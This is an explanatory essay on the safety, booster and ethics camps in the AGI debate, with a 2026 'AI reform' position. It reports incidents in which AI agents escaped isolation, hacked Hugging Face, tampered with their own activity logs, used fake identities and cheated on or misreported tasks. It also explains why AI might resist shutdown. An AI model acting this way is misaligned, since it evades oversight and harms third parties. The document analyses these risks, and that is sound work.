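# The three camps in the debate about AGI (safety, boosters, ethics) and the rise of AI reform

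## AGI and the three groups that argue about it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that could do most of the intellectual or economically valuable work that people now do. Several large companies are trying to build it. People disagree about whether they can, whether they should and who ought to decide, and journalists often sort them into three camps. The safety camp thinks AGI is feasible and fears that humans could lose control of it. Boosters want it built faster. The ethics camp objects to the harm AI already does and to the power of the companies behind it, and many of its members doubt that AGI is coming at all.

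This sorting is rough, but *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that the perceived conflict between "ethics" and "safety" still affects how much people working on AI development and governance trust each other and work together.

### What the terms mean

The definition of AGI usually given as an example is from the 2018 Charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is an economic test. A system must do most paid work better than people do, largely without supervision, but it need not be conscious or think like a person. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording: "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could meet one definition but not the other. For example, a machine that outperformed every living mathematician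 at mathematics but couldn't run a small office for a month would seem very smart but fail the Charter's test.

Older tests of machine intelligence have not lasted well. In Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, a 2026 podcast interview, host Patrick McKenzie recalled that in 2004 his computer science degree treated the Turing test as the universal measure of machine intelligence. (A machine passes if a person chatting with it by text can't tell that it is a machine.) Commercial chatbots now pass, and McKenzie wondered whether the term "AGI" is also no longer useful. OpenAI may be using the term less, since its new principles, as described in heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), give more room to present-day problems than its Charter did. So when one person expects AGI in two years and another calls it a fantasy, they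 may have different machines in mind.

Technical alignment is research on getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. Even a program that wrongly refuses people welfare payments because its owner wanted to save money is aligned in this sense. Bristow and colleagues object that the word "alignment" suggests two well-defined things that engineers only need to match. In practice, someone has to choose which people the system should serve and whether it should follow their goals, their interests or their stated preferences.

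Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A world in which people survive but never again decide anything important would therefore count. McKenzie stressed that people who use the phrase mean literal extinction, in many cases before 2030, though newcomers to the debate tend to hear it as a figure of speech.

Governance covers the laws, regulators, courts, treaties and other public institutions that determine who may build AI and on what terms. The three camps differ on how much governance there should be and whether it matters more than getting the engineering right.

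### The division as Lovely drew it

Garrison Lovely is a freelance journalist on the political left who also takes the safety camp's worries seriously, a combination that was unusual when he started writing about AI. In January 2024 he described the three camps in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, the cover story of the winter issue of Jacobin, a socialist magazine. He spent five months on the article and interviewed or corresponded with about three dozen people. *My Cover Story in Jacobin* (Lovely, 2024) reprints the main passages.

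The ethics community, in his account, fears that "we will entrust biased, brittle, and confabulating systems with too much responsibility" (to confabulate is to make things up without noticing). This would cause familiar problems that grow as the software is used more, and the community proposes to address them with accountability for models, transparency about algorithms and research on fairness in machine learning. Boosters agree with the safety camp that AGI is possible but expect "an indefinite golden age of radical abundance". They worry that regulators will overreact and stifle the technology early.

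Lovely described the safety camp by its fear that an AI could come to see people as an obstacle to its goals, even without malice. He borrowed Stephen Hawking's comparison with the builder of a hydroelectric dam who floods an anthill without hating ants. When he restated the division on Complex Systems, he said this camp believes AGI is possible, perhaps imminent and potentially very dangerous.

The three camps differ mainly on whether AGI is feasible soon and whether it would be good. Safety people and boosters both think it is feasible soon, but disagree about whether it would be good. Much of the ethics camp doubts that AGI is coming soon, and so sees little point in putting that second question ahead of harms people already suffer. The safety camp therefore agrees with the boosters about what the technology can do, and with the ethics camp that companies shouldn't be left to develop it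 as they like.

Lovely drew his map of the camps to argue for an alliance between safety and ethics as well as to describe the debate. He thought their quarrel hid a more important divide, between people trying to make AI more profitable and people trying to make it more human. In Clearer Thinking's *What do socialism and effective altruism have in common?* (2024), a podcast interview, he added that the safety and ethics camps together spend orders of magnitude less on civil society work and lobbying than the industry spends on making AI more capable and on its own lobbying. Readers who don't want the alliance may find his map less natural.

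### The exchange of 2023

Four texts published within seven months show the division. The first, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to human existence. The letter is dated 22 March but became public on 28 March. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its strongest model, earlier that month.

The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and if the labs would not agree to it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors checking them, until systems that followed them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A longer list of governance measures followed:

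- new regulators dedicated to AI, and tracking of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and similar tools to tell synthetic media from real
- auditing and certification, and liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research, and institutions to handle economic and political disruption

The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

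Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in the first days, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI. The Decoder also listed Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, Berkeley professor Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models. Marcus signed even though doubts about language models are usually associated with the ethics camp. The institute now counts 31,810 signatories.

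In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that independent review might "at some point" be important before anyone trained future systems. The signatories quoted this and replied that the point had come. But in the same document, OpenAI called it a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately, saying its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If that is right, a pause in training stronger models would also delay some safety research. The signatories were betting that six months of work on protocols and oversight would be worth more than the research it delayed.

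DAIR (2023), the Distributed AI Research Institute founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, published the reply on 31 March. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* names its four writers as Gebru, Emily M. Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They had written the 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, whose title is a jibe at language models as systems that string together likely words without reference to meaning. The paper is the pause letter's first reference, cited as evidence that AI poses profound risks, and the four did not welcome the citation.

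They objected that the letter inflated what the software can do and drew attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds". The harms they wanted addressed were the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Instead of a pause they asked for regulation:

- people should always be able to tell when they are looking at synthetic media
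- companies should have to document and disclose their training data and model architectures
- builders should answer for what their products put out

They also wanted a say for the people most affected by AI, such as gig workers, artists and immigrants facing automated border controls. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell raised the more practical objection that it was unclear what would count as more powerful than GPT-4.

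Gebru and her co-authors seem to overstate their case when they charge that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The signatories opened with propaganda and lost jobs, and they asked for liability and watermarking. Gebru and her co-authors acknowledged that they had proposed watermarking themselves. Both groups wrote that decisions about AI must not be left to "unelected tech leaders". But the letter doesn't mention the workers who filter a model's outputs or the artists whose work companies took to train one. The groups disagreed more deeply about the source of the danger. The signatories saw it largely in the machines that labs might soon build, while Gebru and her co-authors saw it in the conduct of the companies and argued that talk of digital minds lets those companies avoid responsibility.

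Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence short enough for almost anyone worried about extinction to sign. It says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and proposes no policy. The centre said it wanted to make it easier to voice such concerns and to let experts see how many others shared them.

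Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 30 May, the day the statement was released, that more than 350 people had signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both Turing Award winners, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. The chief executives of three leading AI companies thus endorsed the claim that AI might end humanity while continuing to build it. Lovely told Clearer Thinking that some on the ethics side see such warnings as advertising, since a product that could kill everyone must be very capable. Others he had spoken to thought the people worried about extinction were sincere but mistaken.

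The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, seems to have expected the complaint about present harms. In the press release he named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks for industry and governments to deal with at the same time, but the sentence people signed mentions none of them.

On 16 October the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm a16z, published the boosters' text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). He was its only author, and it had no signatories. In it he argued for markets, growth and faster technology, and warned that slowing AI down would lead to deaths. He asked readers to become "Techno-Optimists" but did not call for any particular law. He also listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" as names for the same long campaign of demoralization against technology, though Gebru and Hendrycks probably would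 not have seen each other as colleagues in one.

### Who chose the labels

Most of the names in this dispute come from opponents or journalists. Lovely wrote that the ethics group is "often labeled" that way and that the boosters are "commonly referred to" as boosters, but he didn't say that either group chose its name. "Doomer", a mocking word for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, is now common in headlines, as in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of Lovely's book. Gebru and her co-authors called the Future of Life Institute "longtermist", a word that does not appear in the pause letter. Longtermism is the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now.

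People in this debate often reject the labels others give them. Andreessen wrote that he and his fellow believers "are not Utopians" and that their philosophy is not political. The next day, Meyer (2023) applied both descriptions to him in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. But they accept some labels. The Center for AI Safety chose its own name, Andreessen embraces "accelerationism", and Mitchell's job title at the AI company Hugging Face was chief ethical scientist.

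Even the names that people accept imply contested claims. Bristow and colleagues point out that if "safety" refers only to extinction, it excludes the harm a biased policing system does to the people it misidentifies. Reserving "ethics" for a different camp has the opposite problem, since a duty to protect future generations is also an ethical claim. They also object to "near term" and "long term", because "near term" can belittle the people it describes as short-sighted, while "long term" lets people congratulate themselves on their foresight. It is safer to use the camp names as shorthand for positions than to classify people by them.

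In 2026 Lovely proposed a fourth position, which he calls AI reform. He introduced it in his book *Obsolete*, published on 29 September, and in *What the AI Tribes Get Wrong*, an Organize Against the Machine podcast episode with the labor organizer Cassie Pritchard. He describes reformers as people who take the technology's power seriously and see governance, not technical research, as the main way to change its direction.

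## The safety camp: why its members expect loss of control

The safety camp's argument has four claims. First, people can build AGI, perhaps soon, and AI will surpass the human level. Second, very capable systems will pursue goals. Third, nobody knows how to reliably give a system the right goals or check that it has them. Fourth, if a system smarter than its makers has the wrong goals, the makers may not get a second chance. Members of the camp broadly accept all four claims but differ a great deal in how sure they are.

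The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is among those most certain that humans will lose control of AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev call it the largest and most established organization concerned with existential risk in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025). In *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to the subject, its research leaders put the likelihood of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond soon and aggressively.

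*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes a more moderate case. Its 22 authors include Bengio and Hinton, but also Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They treat extinction as the most extreme possible outcome of losing control, and they call much of their evidence preliminary.

### The argument step by step

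MIRI expects AI to pass human ability quickly because computers have often done so before. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the board game Go and surpassed every human player within three days. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting more chips. In 2025 MIRI's researchers were uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

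Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is weak evidence about most human work. Chan and colleagues rely on the narrower claim that AI systems are improving at AI research, which is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. Better systems could then help build their successors. If this loop compressed years of progress into months or less, researchers would call it an intelligence explosion.

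When MIRI says such systems would pursue goals, it means that they would keep steering towards an outcome when something gets in their way, which doesn't require feelings or desires. Stockfish, the top chess program, changes its plans whenever an opponent interferes but keeps playing for a win. MIRI argues that long, complicated jobs in an unpredictable world require the same persistence, so companies that train AI for such jobs are also training it to persist.

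If a system's goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person standing on the slope is an obstacle. So is a person who tries to switch the system off or give it a different goal, since either would leave the ball at the bottom. More resources and influence would help with almost any goal, so MIRI expects conflict with humans by default. The argument applies only to systems that can take account of their own situation. The chess program Stockfish never resists when someone closes it, because its calculations include nothing outside the chessboard.

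Researchers divide the problem of giving an AI the right goals into outer alignment, which is choosing a goal that would be safe to pursue, and inner alignment, which is getting any particular goal into the system at all. MIRI thinks inner alignment is the more basic problem because developers don't write a modern AI's goals line by line. They run a training process that adjusts a neural network until its outputs look right, and they can't tell from the resulting network why it makes a given choice. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but left them with a taste for sweet and fatty food, including junk food that does them no good.

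Tests of behaviour may not reveal the mistake. MIRI suggests that you can't find out whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method in which people rate a model's answers, also stops working once people can't judge whether an answer is good. In July 2023 OpenAI said superintelligence would pose this problem and set up a team to work on it, but it disbanded the team ten months later. Chan and colleagues say, more cautiously, that the problem of using AI systems to oversee other AI systems reliably is still unsolved.

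The last claim is that failure could be irreversible. Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail and fixing it, which doesn't work if one of the failures kills everybody. MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than we do and so do about two hundred years of work each week.

MIRI admits that experiments take time, so such a nation wouldn't invent things ten thousand times faster. But it expects a superintelligence to replace repeated trials with careful planning and simulations, as designers of space probes do. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) counters that no amount of intelligence can remove the time limits on empirical research. If so, people would probably have longer to respond, provided they noticed the danger.

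### What 2026 has added

Much of the evidence about AI behaviour in MIRI's introduction came from laboratory demonstrations. By the summer of 2026, there were real incidents. In one, OpenAI gave cybersecurity tests to roughly 1,200 of its agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps), each meant to work in isolation from the others. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization and hacked into Hugging Face to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity.

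Egan (2026) reported for CNN in *Godfather of AI* that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed break-ins by their own agents too. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, revealed that Anthropic's most advanced model had used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code, without anyone prompting it to.

This looks like a small version of what MIRI had described, with agents treating the limits on them as obstacles. The tampering is perhaps the most worrying part, since people need those records to oversee the agents. But these agents were already doing hacking exercises, so their hacking is less surprising than it would be from an agent that books flights. Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who helped popularize the term AGI, told Egan that the models were amoral, not evil, and were just trying to complete their goals. That fits MIRI's view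 that AI can be dangerous without malice. It also means the incidents don't show that the models had any aim beyond finishing the task, and a takeover would seem to need goals that outlast a single test.

The other new evidence concerns AI-led research. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's own measurement, its systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The best AI systems now complete research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. But AI systems still sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

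Whether this leads to an intelligence explosion depends largely on what economists call the returns to research effort, or *r*. Ideas get harder to find, so each advance takes more research labour than the last, but once AI does the research, each advance also supplies more of that labour. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the added labour and progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and progress continues at the same rate. If *r* is above 1, progress speeds up for as long as *r* stays above 1.

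Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed research, progress would speed up tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

That is a lot to build on limited historical data, and several things could get in the way:

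- Researchers need computing power to run experiments. If experiments require proportionally more of it as the largest training runs grow, the limited data suggest that software advances alone could not cause an explosion.
- Some subjects, such as biology, may depend on slow and costly feedback from the real world.
- A few tasks that AI can't do could hold up all the rest, and nobody has good data on which tasks those would be.
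- Training a large model can take three months or more.

Chan and colleagues say that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to trigger an explosion, though they think newer systems are getting close. An explosion would leave less time to correct a system with the wrong goals, but it wouldn't show that any system had them. AI might also speed up safety research.

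### How the claims lead to policies

If AI could soon accelerate its own development, governments need advance warning. Companies use their newest systems internally first, so outsiders may not know how much research AI is doing. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report standard measures of automation and the pace of progress. They say existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover internal use or don't specify what companies must report.

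If capable systems pursue goals in ways their developers didn't intend, someone has to test for this before a company relies on them. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent bodies could evaluate a system before a company deploys it, even internally. They also suggest placing auditors inside some companies, with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model, and running some tests on networks cut off from the outside world.

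Developer safety frameworks are companies' own policies on what safeguards they will adopt once such tests show that a model has reached a given level of capability. One threshold that Anthropic associates with its ASL-4 level is AI that can replicate itself, accumulate resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely. MIRI objects that a cautious company may stop at its threshold while an incautious one carries on.

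Technical research on alignment is the most direct response to the difficulty of instilling and checking goals. Bristow and colleagues describe a stereotype in which the safety camp sees the problem as mainly technical. But MIRI, which has studied the technical side for two decades, no longer expects research to succeed in time. It thinks the work could take several generations of researchers, and it doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would help, because too few experts could tell a workable solution from a fatal one.

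MIRI calls for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until somebody knows how to align it. As a first step, it wants an "off switch", meaning the systems and infrastructure needed to shut down frontier AI projects. Governments would have to track the relevant hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance on who would order a shutdown. MIRI hopes that people who oppose a ban might support the off switch, since it would also help with smaller emergencies.

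Chan and colleagues propose options short of a worldwide ban, such as limits on how far capabilities may increase within a given period, procedures for pausing particular research workloads and tools for verifying international agreements. They also warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except its favourite. Oldenburg and Papyshev, who are outside the camp, share this worry and argue that treating AGI as unavoidable pushes people towards centralized control and away from democratic debate. An off switch does seem to require a good deal of central control.

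### Orthodox and Reform

The safety camp has argued with itself for years. In November 2022, Aaronson, in *Reform AI Alignment*, borrowed the names of two branches of Judaism for its factions. Scott Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist who was then spending a year at OpenAI. His "Orthodox" branch was MIRI and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and he placed himself in the "Reform" branch with, as far as he could tell, a large share of the safety researchers in universities and industry. (This has nothing to do with Lovely's AI reform.) He listed eight differences, including these:

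| Subject | Orthodox | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Public outreach | Of limited value, since most people can't understand the issue | Close to a moral duty |
| Main worry | An AI that deceives people while working to destroy them | At least as much, people who use powerful AI as a weapon |
| Research on existing systems | Of limited interest | One of the only ways to learn which safety ideas work |
| Speed of disaster | Hours or days | Decades, with the danger visible well ahead |
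| Power of pure intelligence | Enough to commandeer physical resources | Limited, since an AI would also need electricity and probably human allies |

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied in the comments that the first three rows were lopsided but basically right and that the last two were unfair to the Orthodox. He pointed out that even Yudkowsky had often spoken of periods like six months. Kokotajlo himself expected the transition to take between a few months and a few years.

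Aaronson's account is now partly out of date. MIRI writes introductions for the voting public and wants governments to act, so it evidently doesn't think outreach is pointless. Incidents like the one at Hugging Face have also strengthened the Reform case for studying existing systems, since they provide feedback that researchers didn't have in 2022. But the two branches still seem to disagree strongly about whether such feedback would apply to a superintelligence.

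### The split over racing

A more recent division concerns what to do. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, writes that people in AI safety have increasingly split into two groups. He describes one as believing that superintelligence is inevitable, usually because of competition or China, and that their own company or country should therefore build it first and safely. He describes the other as believing that nobody should be racing to build it.

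He says people who want to win the race also tend to favour voluntary commitments, while those who oppose it tend to want binding standards like those for medicines. A company can't sell a medicine until independent experts have approved it.

Tegmark's institute published a statement against building superintelligence for now on 22 October 2025, the date on Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories want governments and companies to keep superintelligence off limits until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports building it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the version of the press release now on the institute's site, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

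Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed the open letter, as did Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Tegmark offered the letter to the chief executives of all the US frontier companies, but none signed, not even those who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

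The signatories disagree about what they signed. Russell said in the press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory described it in Asia Times as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Tegmark answers that experts can settle the legal wording once there is political will.

The institute also released a national poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that 95% don't want a race to superintelligence. That reads too much into the poll, since the 95% may include people who are undecided or want different rules.

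Commenters on Tegmark's post raised harder problems. One, who seems to work at OpenAI, objected that superintelligence has no agreed definition and that a ban would drive development into secrecy, which would be terrible for safety. Another, who leaned towards building superintelligence safely and doubted that humanity would have only one try, complained that advocates of a ban have no plan for getting rival powers to comply. A third objected to making public support a condition, because seatbelts and the smallpox vaccine were once unpopular too.

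People also work across this division. Hinton and Bengio signed the call for a prohibition, then wrote the 2026 paper with senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chief executives had not signed the call.

### Whether anything could prove the argument wrong

Sceptics complain that the argument fits any evidence, because an AI's misbehaviour is taken to confirm the danger, while good behaviour may mean it is waiting for a chance to act. Bristow and colleagues report a similar complaint from the ethics camp, that the safety camp assigns probabilities to catastrophe without evidence. Aaronson noted that many people call the whole field a modern religion with its own end-times prophecy.

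MIRI says that even fairly unintelligent humans can act nice until they have a chance to seize power, and that any theory about how a superintelligence would behave once it had that chance can "only be tested once". Kokotajlo conceded in 2022 that feedback from reality was hard to get, and said this was a reason for the Orthodox branch's pessimism.

Aaronson answered the comparison to religion by saying that technology advances whether or not anyone believes in it. This is true, but it leaves open what evidence would count against the argument. A better reply is to consider the claims separately, since most of them could be shown to be false. If AI systems got much better at long tasks without becoming any more persistent, MIRI would be wrong about goals. Measurements of how much computing power experiments need could undermine the case for an intelligence explosion.

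Some members of the camp also give timeframes. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported in *Кръстникът на съвременния AI* that Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of losing control of AI within three years.

MIRI's figure of over 90% is a judgement, because nobody can safely test what a superintelligence would do with real power. MIRI replies that ignorance of the details doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely, just as not knowing the lottery numbers doesn't give you an even chance of winning. Sceptics dispute the assumption behind this reply, that most goals an AI might end up with would be fatal to us. The objection weakens the argument of Chan and colleagues less, because that argument requires only a risk large enough to be worth preparing for. Hinton, who has put the chance of extinction at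 10% to 20%, told CNN that nobody really has a clue what AI will be like in ten years.

### Whether it serves the companies

The other main objection is that talk of extinction is good for business. Bristow and colleagues suggest that it might attract investors and staff by making a company's product seem very powerful. It can also lead to burdensome rules that large companies can afford to follow but their competitors can't. And it can let executives appear to welcome regulation of some future machine while avoiding regulation of the products they sell now, along with awkward questions about copyright and surveillance. Academics who talk about extinction in good faith may therefore help the companies without meaning to. The ethics camp makes the wider claim that future risks distract from present harms.

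MIRI agrees with part of this, writing that the industry's work on aligning superintelligence often seems to serve as a "fig leaf to ward off regulation". Hinton, who used to work at Google, sees the opposite incentive. He told CNN that companies investing in AI have a vested interest in saying that it won't go rogue or cause mass unemployment.

Both could be right, depending on what the speaker asks for. The 2023 statement on extinction proposed no policy and required very little of the executives who signed it. The 2025 statement would have committed them to stop working towards superintelligence, and they did not sign it. So the objection seems strong against companies that warn of extinction and offer voluntary commitments, but weak against people who want to ban what the companies are building.

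The 2026 paper falls somewhere in between. Pachocki, Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz signed it in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). They asked policymakers to consider mandatory reporting and limits that would bind their own employers. They also suggested the strictest reporting and auditing for frontier companies, which makes it harder to argue that these rules would protect the leaders from smaller rivals.

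## The ethics camp: present harms, power and doubt about AGI

The complaint that extinction talk serves the companies is part of a wider case, in which the ethics camp often combines three claims: that AI does measurable harm now, that the cause is who holds power over it, and that talk of AGI is hype. None of these claims implies another, so someone could accept every audit that finds an AI system biased and still expect AGI within five years. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, takes almost the opposite view, that Anthropic and OpenAI can't create superintelligence but could do damage by trying.

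### Harm that people have measured

The classic study, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three commercial products that classify people in photographs as male or female. One came from Microsoft, where Gebru was then a researcher.

They first needed better photographs. In two existing test sets, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so a product could score well on them and still fail on dark faces. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, and they counted the three lightest as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". They ran the products in April and May 2017, with these error rates:

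| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Microsoft's product was 93.7% accurate overall, but darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the sample, accounted for at least 61% of the mistakes of each product tested.

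The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. So Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were of comparable quality and covered the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. They still didn't attribute all the errors to skin colour, since it may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

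These numbers describe products from 2017, and guessing someone's sex from a posed portrait is a different task from finding a suspect in a police database. Errors also cause harm only when somebody relies on the product. Buolamwini and Gebru gave the example of a person wrongly accused of a crime because software confidently misidentified them in security footage.

More recently, AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, examined chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation during regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland. Müller and Spielkamp report in the organization's 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, that the safeguards did not effectively recognize and protect regional candidates. They give no error rates, so this is much weaker evidence than the audit. But the pattern looks similar, since a protection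 that works for famous politicians can fail for people the developers hadn't thought about.

Some of the ethics camp's claims about harm rest more on reasoning than on measurement. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), for instance, argues that chatbots perpetuate gender and racial bias because their training data comes overwhelmingly from white men in rich countries. That is a good reason to expect bias and test for it, but it doesn't show how large the bias is in a given product.

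The ethics camp is no longer the only one concerned with present harms. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and harmed the company in a way that the safety camp had been warning about.

### Who decides

A company can often reduce an error rate by collecting more photographs, but that doesn't settle whether the police should have the software at all or who gets to refuse it. The claim about power concerns these two questions.

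DAIR's *Research Philosophy* describes how to do research if you think power is the problem. DAIR's researchers commit to starting from the needs of communities that AI research usually ignores, paying their collaborators there as they would pay researchers, and putting those communities' needs ahead of deadlines and publications. They want people to be able to refuse an AI system as well as reshape it. They also study decision makers and "tech elites", because they think researchers have largely left these groups unquestioned.

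Gebru founded DAIR after Google fired her in December 2020, when she was co-leading its Ethical AI team. Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots* links the firing to her refusal to take her name off a paper criticizing large language models. DAIR says Google fired her for raising issues of discrimination in the workplace. Her supporters can cite the firing as an example of a company deciding which criticism of its technology to fund.

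Müller and Spielkamp apply the argument about power to AGI. They say AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but object to how people argue about those risks. They first object that treating AGI as inevitable changes the question from what kinds of AI people want to how to align the kind that is coming.

The ethics camp also objects to the arithmetic of longtermism and of effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. An expected value is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its worth. If a trillion people might live in the future, a 1% chance of saving them counts as ten billion lives, which is more than the number of people now alive. No policy that only helps people today can score as high. But the 1% is someone's opinion, not a frequency observed over many trials, as with a coin toss, and nobody can include dignity or a right to fair treatment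 in the calculation.

They argue that this suits the companies because extinction risk does no damage to profits if AI remains controllable, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to collect them. A company can therefore fund research on extinction without putting its current business at risk, whereas a law on emotional manipulation by chatbots could threaten that business.

This seems right about some longtermists but wrong about much of the safety camp. MIRI puts the probability of extinction above 90%, so it can argue that the problem is urgent without appealing to a trillion future people. It also wants a worldwide ban, which would make no sense if it thought AGI was inevitable. Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, recommends in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) playing down longtermism in public debate, because it is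 simpler to say that AI may, within years, kill people who are alive now.

Instead of forecasts, Müller and Spielkamp want systematic assessments of how a system affects fundamental rights, tests of chatbots in local settings, and investigations into data centres and the working conditions of the people who train AI. They think this would also help with distant dangers, because human rights violations can weaken democracy, a weakened democracy is worse at coordinating, and a society that can't coordinate can't deal with an existential threat. They find this route to disaster about as plausible as misaligned AI and suspect that longtermists neglect it because it is hard to model, though they concede that showing such a bias would take empirical research.

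The main objection is that holding people accountable usually starts after something has gone wrong, while the safety camp fears a failure that nobody could correct. Assessments before release partly address this objection, provided the assessors know what to look for. The ethics camp would reply that a government which can't make a company document its training data today is unlikely to manage a superintelligence later.

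Another problem, according to Oldenburg and Papyshev, is that some critical scholars believe AI's harms are too deeply embedded for governance to help. But they also say that the same tradition favours regulation and informed the European Union's AI Act, so not everyone in it can be fatalistic. DAIR doesn't seem to be. *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*, the MacArthur Foundation's page about its grants to DAIR, traces the institute's work to a belief that AI is "not inevitable" and its harms are preventable.

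### What the "stochastic parrots" paper claimed

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked how big language models should get. They defined a language model as a system trained to predict pieces of text from the surrounding text. The largest models had 8.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in 2019 and 1.57 trillion in 2021.

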